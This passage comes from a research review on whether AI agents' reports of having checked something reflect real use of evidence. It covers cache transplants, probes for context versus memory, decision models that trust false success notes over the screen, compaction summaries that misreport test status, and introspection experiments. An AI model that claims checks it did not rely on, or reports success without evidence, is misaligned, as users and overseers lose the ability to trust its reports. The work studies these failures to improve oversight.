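Here v_D and v_R are the donor's and recipient's value vectors, u is the steering direction scaled to length 1, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. In two dimensions, for example, v_D = (5, 2), v_R = (1, 4) and u = (1, 0) would give (1, 2), which has the recipient's first number and the donor's second. The researchers also fitted directions for the keys, and restored those by rotating each key to keep its length the same.

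| Change to the recipient's question and answer cache | OLMo-3-7B: reports changed | Qwen3-8B: reports changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything from the donor | 100% | 100% |
| Copy everything, then restore the fitted components | 1.1% | 0% |
| Copy everything, then restore other components of similar size | 100% | 94.7% |
| Copy only the donor's fitted components | 97.9% | 100% |

This is better evidence than steering because it uses only values that occurred in real runs, without amplifying them. It also shows that the report depends on a small part of the cache. The fitted components made up 12% to 16% of the squared difference between donor and recipient values, and 25% to 36% of the difference between keys. Both the keys and the values were needed, because when the researchers restored only the values, half of OLMo's reports and a third of Qwen's still changed. They ran this test only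 on the two smaller models, using only pairs of true and irrelevant documents.

The steering direction also affected which source the model answered from. The researchers applied it at α = 2 while the model read the question and wrote its answer, always against the instructions. When the instructions were to trust a false document, steering toward memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the true fact. When the instructions favoured the model's own knowledge, steering toward the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the false one. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise found that making a model copy from its context is easier than making it recall from memory.

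### Evidence that was available and evidence that was used

These experiments used dialogues under 300 tokens and one wording of the source question, with two possible replies. The researchers also removed runs in which the model's original report did not match the expected source. The results therefore show what the reports depend on, but not how accurate they are in general.

The experiments also don't show what the trace represents. It might record that the context contained support for the answer, or that the model took the answer from the context. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, a model that also learned this in training could answer from either source. Both kinds of trace would lead the model to report the document as its source, and the transplant would carry over either one.

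Removing the document before the model answers would not show whether the model had read the answer or recalled it. Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such tests miss causes when either of two causes is enough to produce the effect. Without the document, the model would still answer "Paris" from memory, so the document would seem to have played no part even if the model had copied from it.

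Afendulev and colleagues tried to isolate the model's use of a document by keeping the same false document and changing only the instructions. The model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. They took the difference between the two runs and subtracted the effect of the instructions, estimated from runs with an irrelevant document. Applying the resulting direction to the answer's cached values in runs with false documents changed 100% of Qwen's reports from "document" to "knowledge" and 72% of OLMo's. However, the document supported "Tokyo" but not "Paris", so support for the answer still changed along with use of the document. The direction might also partly reflect the different words in the two answers.

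Work on citations suggests that a model's internal state may carry a trace of whether information was available in its context. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the answer, from a faithful one, which the answer depended on. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B add a citation. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an unrelated one. Copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The state at the answer was not one of the main influences. The model seemed to rely largely on whether the subject of the question appeared in the document.

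A model can also cite a document because of a superficial match in wording. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. They copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the first article was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved this way. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The planted words could include the answer, and some of these models may have read it there, so the test doesn't prove that every moved citation was unfaithful.

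This gap matters more for checking than do the short dialogues or the single question wording. An agent that has run the tests may still write "The tests pass" only because the code looks right. A trace that the test result was available could then lead it to report that the claim came from that result. The user would assume the result had informed the claim, when the agent would have written the same sentence without it. If the next test run failed in a less obvious way, the same agent might still report success.

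Evidence that the agent used the test results would be more informative than evidence that they were available, because a claim that depended on the results might have been different if the tests had failed. It still would not show that the tests were the right ones or up to date. For a user who only wants to know whether the claim is supported, it is enough that the results were available, but the agent's source report would then have to reflect what the evidence establishes, not just that some output contains matching words.

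### Probes for context and memory

The same ambiguity affects probes meant to identify an answer's source. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model had taken a name from its context or from memory. To obtain reliable labels, they first tested which names from Wikipedia passages each model could supply without the passage. They then removed the names the model knew, so that it had to recall them, and left in the ones it had to read. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called".

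The probes used hidden states from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their best macro-F1 scores were 95% to 96%, using the state at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage scored 65% to 68%, so wording alone does not explain the probes' higher scores.

Brink and colleagues then applied a simple version of the probe, without retraining, to two other sets of questions. On questions whose answers were in a passage, it was right 92% to 98% of the time for two of the models and over 99% for the third. On questions without a passage, which the models had to answer from memory, it was right at least 95% of the time. A probe that only detected whether there was a passage would also do well on these two sets, so the researchers paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

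The probe's accuracy on Llama fell to 72% when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage, and that of a more complex probe fell to 54%. Both probes seem to have responded partly to whether the answer was present in the context.

In the probe's training data, only one source could supply each name, so the model always used the one that was available. When Brink and colleagues tested questions that the model could answer from either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. They conclude that models usually use the context when both sources are available. But they had no independent way to tell which source had produced these answers, so the probe might have detected only that the context contained them.

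Cases where the prompt and the model's memory disagree are a better test, because the answer shows which one the model followed. On prompts that contradicted what the model knew, the probe's macro-F1 was 77% to 81%. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the presence of relevant text. But only the answers from context repeated a word in the prompt, which could account for some of the probe's success.

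The model also made more errors when it appeared to draw on the wrong source. When it knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70% more common among answers that the probe attributed to the passage. When it needed the passage, errors were about 30% more common among answers attributed to memory. A developer could use the probe to decide which answers to verify, though many answers from the right source were still wrong.

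### Recognising a familiar document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a different kind of evidence. They reasoned that a model is more likely to answer from memory if it saw the document in training. They ran models with and without a document in the context and measured how their hidden states changed:

shift = ⟨h_with − h_without, v⟩

Here h is the hidden state at the last token in a given layer, and v is the direction along which the differences vary most. A classifier used the shifts from several layers, along with some output features, to distinguish Wikipedia passages that were probably in the models' training data from newer ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text. Leaving out the output features made almost no difference.

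Yu and colleagues emphasise that this does not show which source produced an answer. A model may have seen a document in training and still read the answer from the copy in its context. It may also recall an answer when given a new document, because the document resembles something it saw earlier. The classifier detects a difference between groups of documents, and the researchers have no record of which source the model used in any one case.

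The groups may also differ in other ways because the familiar passages date from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February 2018. When Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by topic, the AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 in the three models they tested, but matching topics does not remove every effect of date. On another dataset, the classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to differences in where its documents came from.

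They call for experiments that force a model to use one source, and for interventions on its internal states, to move from detecting familiarity to identifying the source of an answer. Brink and colleagues forced the model to use one source, and Afendulev and colleagues intervened on the cache. When both sources supported an answer, neither group could establish which one had produced it.

### Running the transplant on a tool result

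No one has tried the transplant on a tool result, and the method would need several changes to work on an agent's session. Suppose one agent runs the tests and sees "14 passed", while another lists the files in a folder. Both then write "The tests pass." The experimenter would have to pad the commands and outputs to the same length, keep all the later text identical, and transplant the cache for that text. The source question would become "Did you see a test result, or did you infer this?"

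Two agents rarely write the same words after seeing different outputs, so the experimenter would probably have to write the text for them. But models sometimes treat planted words differently from their own, as the authorship experiments showed. In an experiment by Lindsey, injecting a concept before a planted word made Claude more likely to accept that it had intended the word. The experimenter would also have to control the agent's reasoning, because an agent that had written "I saw 14 tests pass" there could identify the source of its claim from that sentence, without needing a hidden trace.

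The cached information might not last until the agent writes its report. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing*, clearing old tool results from a conversation invalidates the cached text that follows. The system must then reprocess the later text without the result, which would remove any trace held only in the cache. Afendulev and colleagues avoided this by keeping the old cache entries when they deleted a document. Some newer models also make the transplant harder. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Mouseli and Moayedi tested, uses linear attention in some layers. These layers keep a running summary instead of separate keys and values for each token, so a single passage has no entries of its own to copy.

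Directions fitted to questions about capitals may not work for test results. Shih and colleagues found that a direction learned on the task they were testing closed 57% of the gap between confident and doubtful claims, while one learned on another task closed only 9%.

A test result can also go out of date, unlike the capital of France. In the locked-file experiment described earlier, the agent often acted on a note that a later event had made wrong, and a trace of having seen "14 passed" might likewise persist after the result is out of date. The experiment should therefore include both current and outdated test results, to see whether the agent reports them differently.

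To test whether an agent used a result or merely had it available, the experimenter could replay each run with the output changed to "2 failed, 12 passed" and let the agent write its own report. Unlike removing the result, this gives the agent a reason to change its claim. If it still writes "The tests pass", it was not relying on the output. The experimenter could then take the cached states from the original runs and compare those of agents that changed their claim with those of agents that didn't. All of these agents had a passing result available, so a consistent difference across many tasks would be evidence of a trace of use. The experimenter could then transplant that trace and let the agent choose whether to rerun the tests, to see whether the trace affects this decision as well as the report.

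## When the agent's record says an action worked and the screen says it did not

An agent operating a phone usually writes a note about what it just did before it acts again. Sometimes a tap misses, and the agent notes that Wi-Fi is on while the next screen shows it is off. The agent needs no further check, because the screen is already in its context. *Claim Laundering* tests whether the agent's next decision follows the note or the screen.

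The study tests decision models, which choose an agent's next step without writing any text. A decision model reads the goal, the record of earlier steps and a text description of the current screen, and gives a probability to each option on a fixed list, such as "click", "scroll" or "complete". This is faster and cheaper than having a language model write out its choice. One such model, Jev, came out in September 2026, but its weights are not public, so the researchers could measure only its outputs. They also tested open models, including several from the decider and Kev families.

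In one case, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi. The agent's record contained a tap on the toggle and the note "successfully completed: Turn on Wi-Fi," but the screen showed the toggle as off. The decision model assigned stopping a probability of 0.65, so it marked the task as done. A probe trained on other goals and applied to the same model's hidden state estimated the probability that the step had worked at 0.00.

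### Five versions of one step

The researchers wrote five versions of each of 1,235 decision points, keeping the goal and the options the same.

| Version | Record lists the action | Record claims success | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | The action worked |
| Done + claim | Yes | Yes | The action worked |
| Honest | No | No | Nothing has changed yet |
| Logged | Yes | No | Nothing has changed |
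| Logged + claim | Yes | Yes | Nothing has changed |

The decision points came from three domains. The phone cases used real screens from 245 apps. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a failed action returns "Nothing happens." In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the page shows that the required product options are still unselected. In each domain, one decision makes sense only if the step worked: declaring the task complete, moving on to the next subgoal, or buying the product.

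Let L be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives this decision. Three differences show how much each part of the input raises it:

- Observation: L(Done) − L(Logged)
- Logged action: L(Logged) − L(Honest)
- Success claim: L(Logged + claim) − L(Logged)

These are the average differences on phones, with the share of "Logged + claim" cases in which the model wrongly declared the task complete:

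| Model | Observation | Logged action | Success claim | Wrongly complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | +0.05 | +1.10 | +0.80 | 95% |
| Kev-4B | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.32 | 96% |
| decider-12b | +0.21 | +1.10 | +0.56 | 84% |
| Jev | +0.61 | +2.31 | +0.95 | 88% |

Raising e to the power of a difference gives a ratio of probabilities. For decider-4b, the logged action gives e^1.10, or about 3. If the model gave "complete" a probability of 0.10 before the agent acted, a failed tap in the record would raise it to about 0.30, and a false success claim would then raise it to about 0.67. A screen showing that the tap had worked would raise the 0.30 only to about 0.32.

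For the four models tested in all three domains, either the logged action or the success claim had a larger average effect than the observation in all 12 combinations of model and domain. The difference could be small, as for Kev-4B in ALFWorld, where the claim added 0.32 and the observation 0.28. When a step failed but the record contained a success claim, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. The larger Kev-9B, tested only on phones, responded more to the screen than to either part of the record, but it still declared 65% of these failures complete.

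The logarithms may understate the effect of the observation. Its effect is measured from a version in which the logged action has already raised the probability, which can't exceed 1. If that probability is already 0.8, even a conclusive screen can raise its natural logarithm by at most 0.22. The rates of wrong decisions don't have this problem, and they are high.

The bias was already present in Qwen3.5-4B, the general language model from which decider-4b and Kev-4B were made, so training for decisions did not create it. In the same test, a success claim added 0.51 to the logarithm, while the screen added 0.02.

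### What the hidden states contain

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state from which each open model produces its answer, to predict whether the last step had worked. They tested the probes on apps, tasks and shopping goals that were not in the training data. The most informative test uses only cases where the step was recorded as successful, because that entry is then the same in every case and can't help predict the outcome.

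On phones, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in this test, while the models' own probabilities for "complete" reached 0.51 to 0.61. Some of the models therefore hardly distinguished success from failure in their decisions, although their hidden states contained information about the difference.

In ALFWorld and WebShop, the probes scored a perfect 1.00, but so did a classifier that read only the text. Failures there leave fixed traces such as "Nothing happens.", and a probe can succeed by detecting them. The perfect scores therefore don't show that the models had worked out whether an action succeeded. In WebShop, the models' own outputs scored only 0.53 to 0.65. Since a word-counting program could find the answer, these low scores are hard to attribute to the difficulty of the task.

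On phones, the text classifier reached 0.59 on the full set of cases, and the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80. The comparison favours the probes because the classifier's only input was word counts from the screen, without the user's goal. "Wi-Fi toggle: Off" is a failure if the user wanted Wi-Fi on and a success if they wanted it off. The probes' lead suggests that the models had related the screen to the task, but a baseline that included the goal would be a stricter test.

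The probes detect whether an action worked, not whether the agent checked. All five versions include a current observation, so the agent has always looked at the screen. To test for a signal of checking, an experimenter could add a version that logs the action but leaves out the screen after it. A model that tracks its evidence should treat the outcome as unknown. The large effect of a logged action suggests that these models would often treat the action as successful instead.

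### Where the record takes over

The researchers used activation patching to find the layers at which each part of the input reaches the decision. They patched decider-4b's hidden state at the answer position, one layer at a time, between versions of the same step. Patching before layer 16 of 32 had no effect. At layer 24, it restored 60% of the observation's effect on phones and 72% in ALFWorld, but only 25% and 21% of the success claim's effect. By layer 30, it restored 62% and 46% of the claim's effect. In the larger decider-12b, the observation also reached the decision before the claim did.

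These percentages describe when each effect arises, not how large it is. The claim's total effect is usually larger, so 25% of it can be more than 60% of the observation's effect. The percentages also come only from pairs whose log probabilities differed by more than 0.2. On phones, the screen changed decider-4b's log probability by an average of 0.05, so the 60% comes from unusual cases in which the screen made a clear difference.

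The record's influence reaches the answer position late, but it has apparently spread to later words in the text by layer 20. When the researchers deleted the record's words from layer 20 onward, decider-4b still accepted 59% of failed steps in ALFWorld, the same as without the deletion. Deleting them from layer 12 onward reduced this to 26%.

Leaving the record out from the start isn't a good solution either, because the record also shows how far the task has progressed. Without it, the phone model rejected 93% of correct completions.

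### Using the signal to block a decision

The researchers turned the probe into a veto called EVIGATE. When the decision model proposes to stop, move on or buy, the veto reads the hidden state at a middle layer and estimates how likely it is that the last step worked. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent takes the best remaining option instead. The veto adds at most 2% to decision time.

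They tested it in running agents, making 30% of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop. The phone agent ran in a text simulator where the decisive tap failed on 40% of first attempts. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
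| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| EVIGATE, trained on states from the same setting | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| EVIGATE, trained on the five constructed versions | Not tested | 58.2% | 2.5% |

The veto helped in all three settings, but in ALFWorld it was only 3 points better than random vetoes, a difference that could be due to chance. About 80% of the steps it evaluated there had failed, so almost any veto gave the agent a useful second attempt. WebShop is a better test of precision because random vetoes made the agent perform worse there.

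Asking the decision model whether the step had worked did about as well as the probe in two of the settings, but it did not help in WebShop.

The last row shows that the probe's success on constructed cases did not carry over to running agents. In WebShop, this version of the veto blocked 95% of purchases. The live records differed from the constructed cases in having a written thought at every step and in the sequence of pages. The probe might still have ranked successes above failures, with a threshold that no longer fitted, but we can't tell from the completion rates. It could also have learned how failure looks in one format instead of a general signal that an action had worked.

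Fine-tuning had a similar limit. Training decider-4b on phone cases reduced how often it wrongly declared a task complete when the record said a failed action had worked, from 91% to 47% on new phone apps. Its error rates in ALFWorld and WebShop stayed above 90%.

### Summaries that report success

The success claims in the five versions came from templates. To test whether a model would write such claims itself, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B summarise 200 failed phone actions. They showed it the screens from before and after each action, which were identical, and instructed it to be critical. It still reported success in 78 summaries (39%). The same model classified the summaries, and no person checked its classifications.

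These false summaries influenced the next decision. Decider-4b declared the task complete in 77% of cases after reading a false summary and 26% after reading an accurate one. The rates were 94% and 48% for Kev-4B, and 80% and 27% for Jev.

The decision model could at least see the screen. In a long session, the surrounding program often replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction, so that the session fits in the context window. As with the "inherited line" at the start, the agent can then distinguish a check from an assumption only if the summary records which it was.

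*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compaction disrupts agents' work. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped it partway through, and had another model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than it had originally needed. It finished 68.5% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the summaries, and 56.7% on average across twelve models.

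Summaries presented an unresolved idea as a settled conclusion without new evidence in 56.7% of the runs that failed early and 46.0% of the runs that used up their steps. They also misreported the state of the work, including whether tests had passed, in 55.2% and 44.6% of these runs, respectively. A model assigned the labels, and the researchers reviewed only some of them. The labels cover only failed runs, so these figures can't show how often an agent succeeded despite the same errors.

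In one search task, an agent had run 145 rounds of searches without finding a candidate answer, although the right article had appeared in the results and the agent had never opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary named the article and marked the lead as unconfirmed, and the agent then confirmed it in three steps. In another task, all twelve summaries kept the central fact but differed in how certain they made it sound. Chen and colleagues report that this difference separated the runs that succeeded quickly from those that ran out of steps.

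### Where the unsupported entries come from

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, analysed 667 summaries that OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, produced during tasks in simulated apps. They traced summary entries back to their sources and counted an entry as supported if a tool output or the previous summary established it.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
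|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Most of the unsupported entries are not false reports of checks. A plan to send an email, for example, has no source in any tool output, and the user's original instructions did not count as a source. Jev, which labelled the entries, tends to reject some that do have support, so Min and Chen consider the percentages upper bounds. But the previous summary did count as a source, which could hide some assumptions, because an unsupported entry that survives one compaction can count as supported at the next.

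The unsupported entries caused harm. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that the researchers analysed, the agent failed by acting on a particular entry in its summary. Tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and provided no support for the other 22. In one run, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded a plan to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

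Removing unsupported entries after each compaction raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The method does not label the entries it keeps, so the agent still can't tell which came from a tool output and which from an earlier summary.

### Keeping "unconfirmed" attached to a claim

A summary can keep a claim but drop the word "unconfirmed". In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the format of the original note affects this. Each of 60 claims appeared once with its status in brackets and once with its status in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words.

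| Model | Status survived in brackets | Status survived in a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

Making the bracketed note longer did not help. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped roughly half of the claims in both formats. The word limits are much tighter than those agents usually face, and both models are old, so the size of the difference may not apply to current systems. For a coding agent, the corresponding field could be "TESTS: not run since last edit", a kind of stored label that human memory seems to lack.

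Memory software can also remove uncertainty even when it has plenty of room to record it. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two commercial memory products stored a passing remark about a colleague's role as a plain fact. When the role changed outside the conversation, nothing in the entry showed that it might be out of date, and an agent kept basing decisions on it. When the change came up in the conversation, both products updated the entry. In other tests, agents usually gave hedged statements less weight, but they trusted flat statements about equally with or without a named source.

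A model's hidden states may carry some information about whether it needs evidence that is no longer in its context. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to predict when an agent needed such evidence in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.549 for predictions from simple features such as context length.

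### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Models can fail to use what they know even without a misleading record. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves.

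The researchers used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key and the door was open. They also fitted a second model to its choices to infer how much it valued each possible next position. The belief-action gap compares the move it made with the best move according to these estimates:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

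Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell 1 and a 20% chance that it is in cell 2. Moving right is worth 3 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 2, while moving up is worth 1 from cell 1 and 2 from cell 2. The expected values are 2.4 for right and 1.2 for up, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 1.2.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning did not make the model's position easier to decode, and the probes' exact accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on positions left out of their training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without sharpening those beliefs.

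However, the gap is only as reliable as the inferred values. The fitted model correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the larger gap before reasoning may therefore be due to inferred values that described those moves poorly.

The clearest cases, which don't depend on these values, are three decisions in which the model moved into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly said that direction was blocked. The question may have led the model to look up something it had not considered when choosing. Three selected failures also can't show how common this mismatch is.

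A larger comparison tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 161 cases, the preference changed from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, both before and after the change, the model correctly answered six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. It might still have been wrong about something the questions didn't cover, such as the route to the goal.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice directly. Steering its hidden states toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector did. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct switched the preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5%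 of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, so the weak results from steering are inconclusive. But one sentence with no new evidence was often enough to change the decision, as with the false success claims.

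## Whether models can report their own internal states

An agent asked whether it really ran the tests may answer "Yes, I checked." It might say this because something in its internal state marks the claim as checked, or only because a careful worker usually would. As with source reports, researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing a model's internal state while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1.

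### A word the model never chose

Lindsey showed models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the hidden states at the original sentence, which comes before the planted word, and asked the same question. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the planted word less often. Sometimes it invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the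 other models. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the planted word's own vector after that word did not have a similar effect.

The sentence and the planted word were the same with and without the vector, so the model's verdict must depend partly on its earlier internal states. Lindsey interprets this as the model comparing the word with a stored prediction of what it was going to say, which serves as a record of its intention. But the vector went into the hidden states of the sentence itself, so it may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about and made "bread" look like a natural response when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey accepts a range of possibilities between recomputing an answer and looking up an old intention.

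An experimenter can falsify the record, whatever it contains. The model claimed the word "bread" as its own, though it never chose it. As described earlier, G. and Lindsey made Llama 3.1 70B deny having written its own words by replacing the cached question. They also made it accept planted text as its own. In five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that a planted opening was not its own. When the researchers replaced the cached question with one that asked for the planted topic, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

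An agent's record of what it intended to do would be poor evidence of what it checked. An agent that planned to run the tests and expected them to pass might be in much the same internal state as one that saw them pass. If both agents judged whether they had checked a claim by whether it matched their earlier expectations, both would say they had. No one has tested this, but people make a similar mistake when they confuse imagining an action with performing it.

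Models can also notice planted text when their internal states haven't been altered. In the prefill awareness study described earlier, Wang and colleagues planted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie ones. When asked, Claude recognised 9% to 35% of these cases, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned text it had written itself. With the most helpful prompts, it recognised 95% of planted reasoning.

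Claude often reacted to planted text without reporting that it was planted. In 28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference after a planted earlier turn but still claimed that turn as its own. In another 4%, it disowned the turn but kept the planted preference. Some of its correct reports relied on superficial clues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages, and Claude cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages.

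### Noticing an injected concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect anything. In one failed trial, the injected concept "ocean" affected the response even though the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model often wrote about the concept without answering the question, or produced garbled text.

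Naming the concept is the less impressive half of the task, because steering a model toward "ocean" makes it likely to write about oceans anyway. Answering "yes" seems to require more, since the "ocean" vector does not obviously make "yes" more likely. Much of the dispute is about whether it does require more.

### A general shift toward "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the yes-or-no test on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked at the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 below "no". After they adjusted for this difference, accuracy seemed to be 97.3% for strong injections into the first layer.

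They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the injection raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. In this model, the apparent detection was just a general shift toward "yes".

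Lindsey had tried to rule this out by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy*, a later analysis of open models, points out that such a control can miss a shift. If only "yes" and "no" are possible and d is the logit of "yes" minus that of "no", then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

Suppose an injection raises d by 3. For a question whose answer is obviously "no", where d starts at −8, the chance of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, and the experimenter will probably see no change. For a less certain question, such as one about injected thoughts, d might start at −2, and the chance of "yes" would rise from 12% to 73%. The model could therefore start answering "yes" only to the question about injected thoughts, even though the injection raised d equally for both.

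The same analysis tested 14 open models and found that, on average, injections shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to factual questions. Some models showed large differences, but in opposite directions. Injections also pushed several models toward answering "no" to questions whose answer is obviously "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. The injections seem to have reduced the models' confidence in their answers more than they increased their tendency to agree.

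A general shift cannot explain all of Hahami and colleagues' results. In another test, they showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked which it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the vectors were injected into early layers. In early layers, a hidden state is still close to the word it represents, so the injection may have affected the model much as a strange word in the text would.

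### Knowing that something happened, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran Lindsey's detection task on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was no injection.

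Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas guesses based on partial recognition should have resembled the correct concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but do not learn its content from the same mechanism.

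Lederman and Mahowald's controls suggest that models detect injected thoughts less often than the headline rates imply. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection into another model as readily as one into itself. At a layer where these rates differed, it still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same layer, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is real.

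*Introspection or entropy* tested whether models could tell which concept had been injected. Each question named either the injected concept or a different one, and none of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the concepts matched.

An agent's report that "I checked this" is useful only if the agent can connect the check with a particular claim and its result. Detecting that something unusual happened is not enough. An agent that could detect an unusual internal state, but not whether it concerned "oceans" or "masquerades", would be unlikely to know whether it ran a test before or after the last edit.

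### Where the ability comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (ICML), Macar and colleagues (2026) argue that models' detection of injected thoughts is more than a bias toward one answer. With several versions of the question, their main model, Gemma 3 27B, never claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected. Before its training as an assistant, the same model made that claim in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one.

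The researchers compared saved versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to find out which stage of training enabled it to distinguish the two kinds of trial. It could not do so after training on example answers, but could after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Similar training with shuffled preferences had almost no effect.

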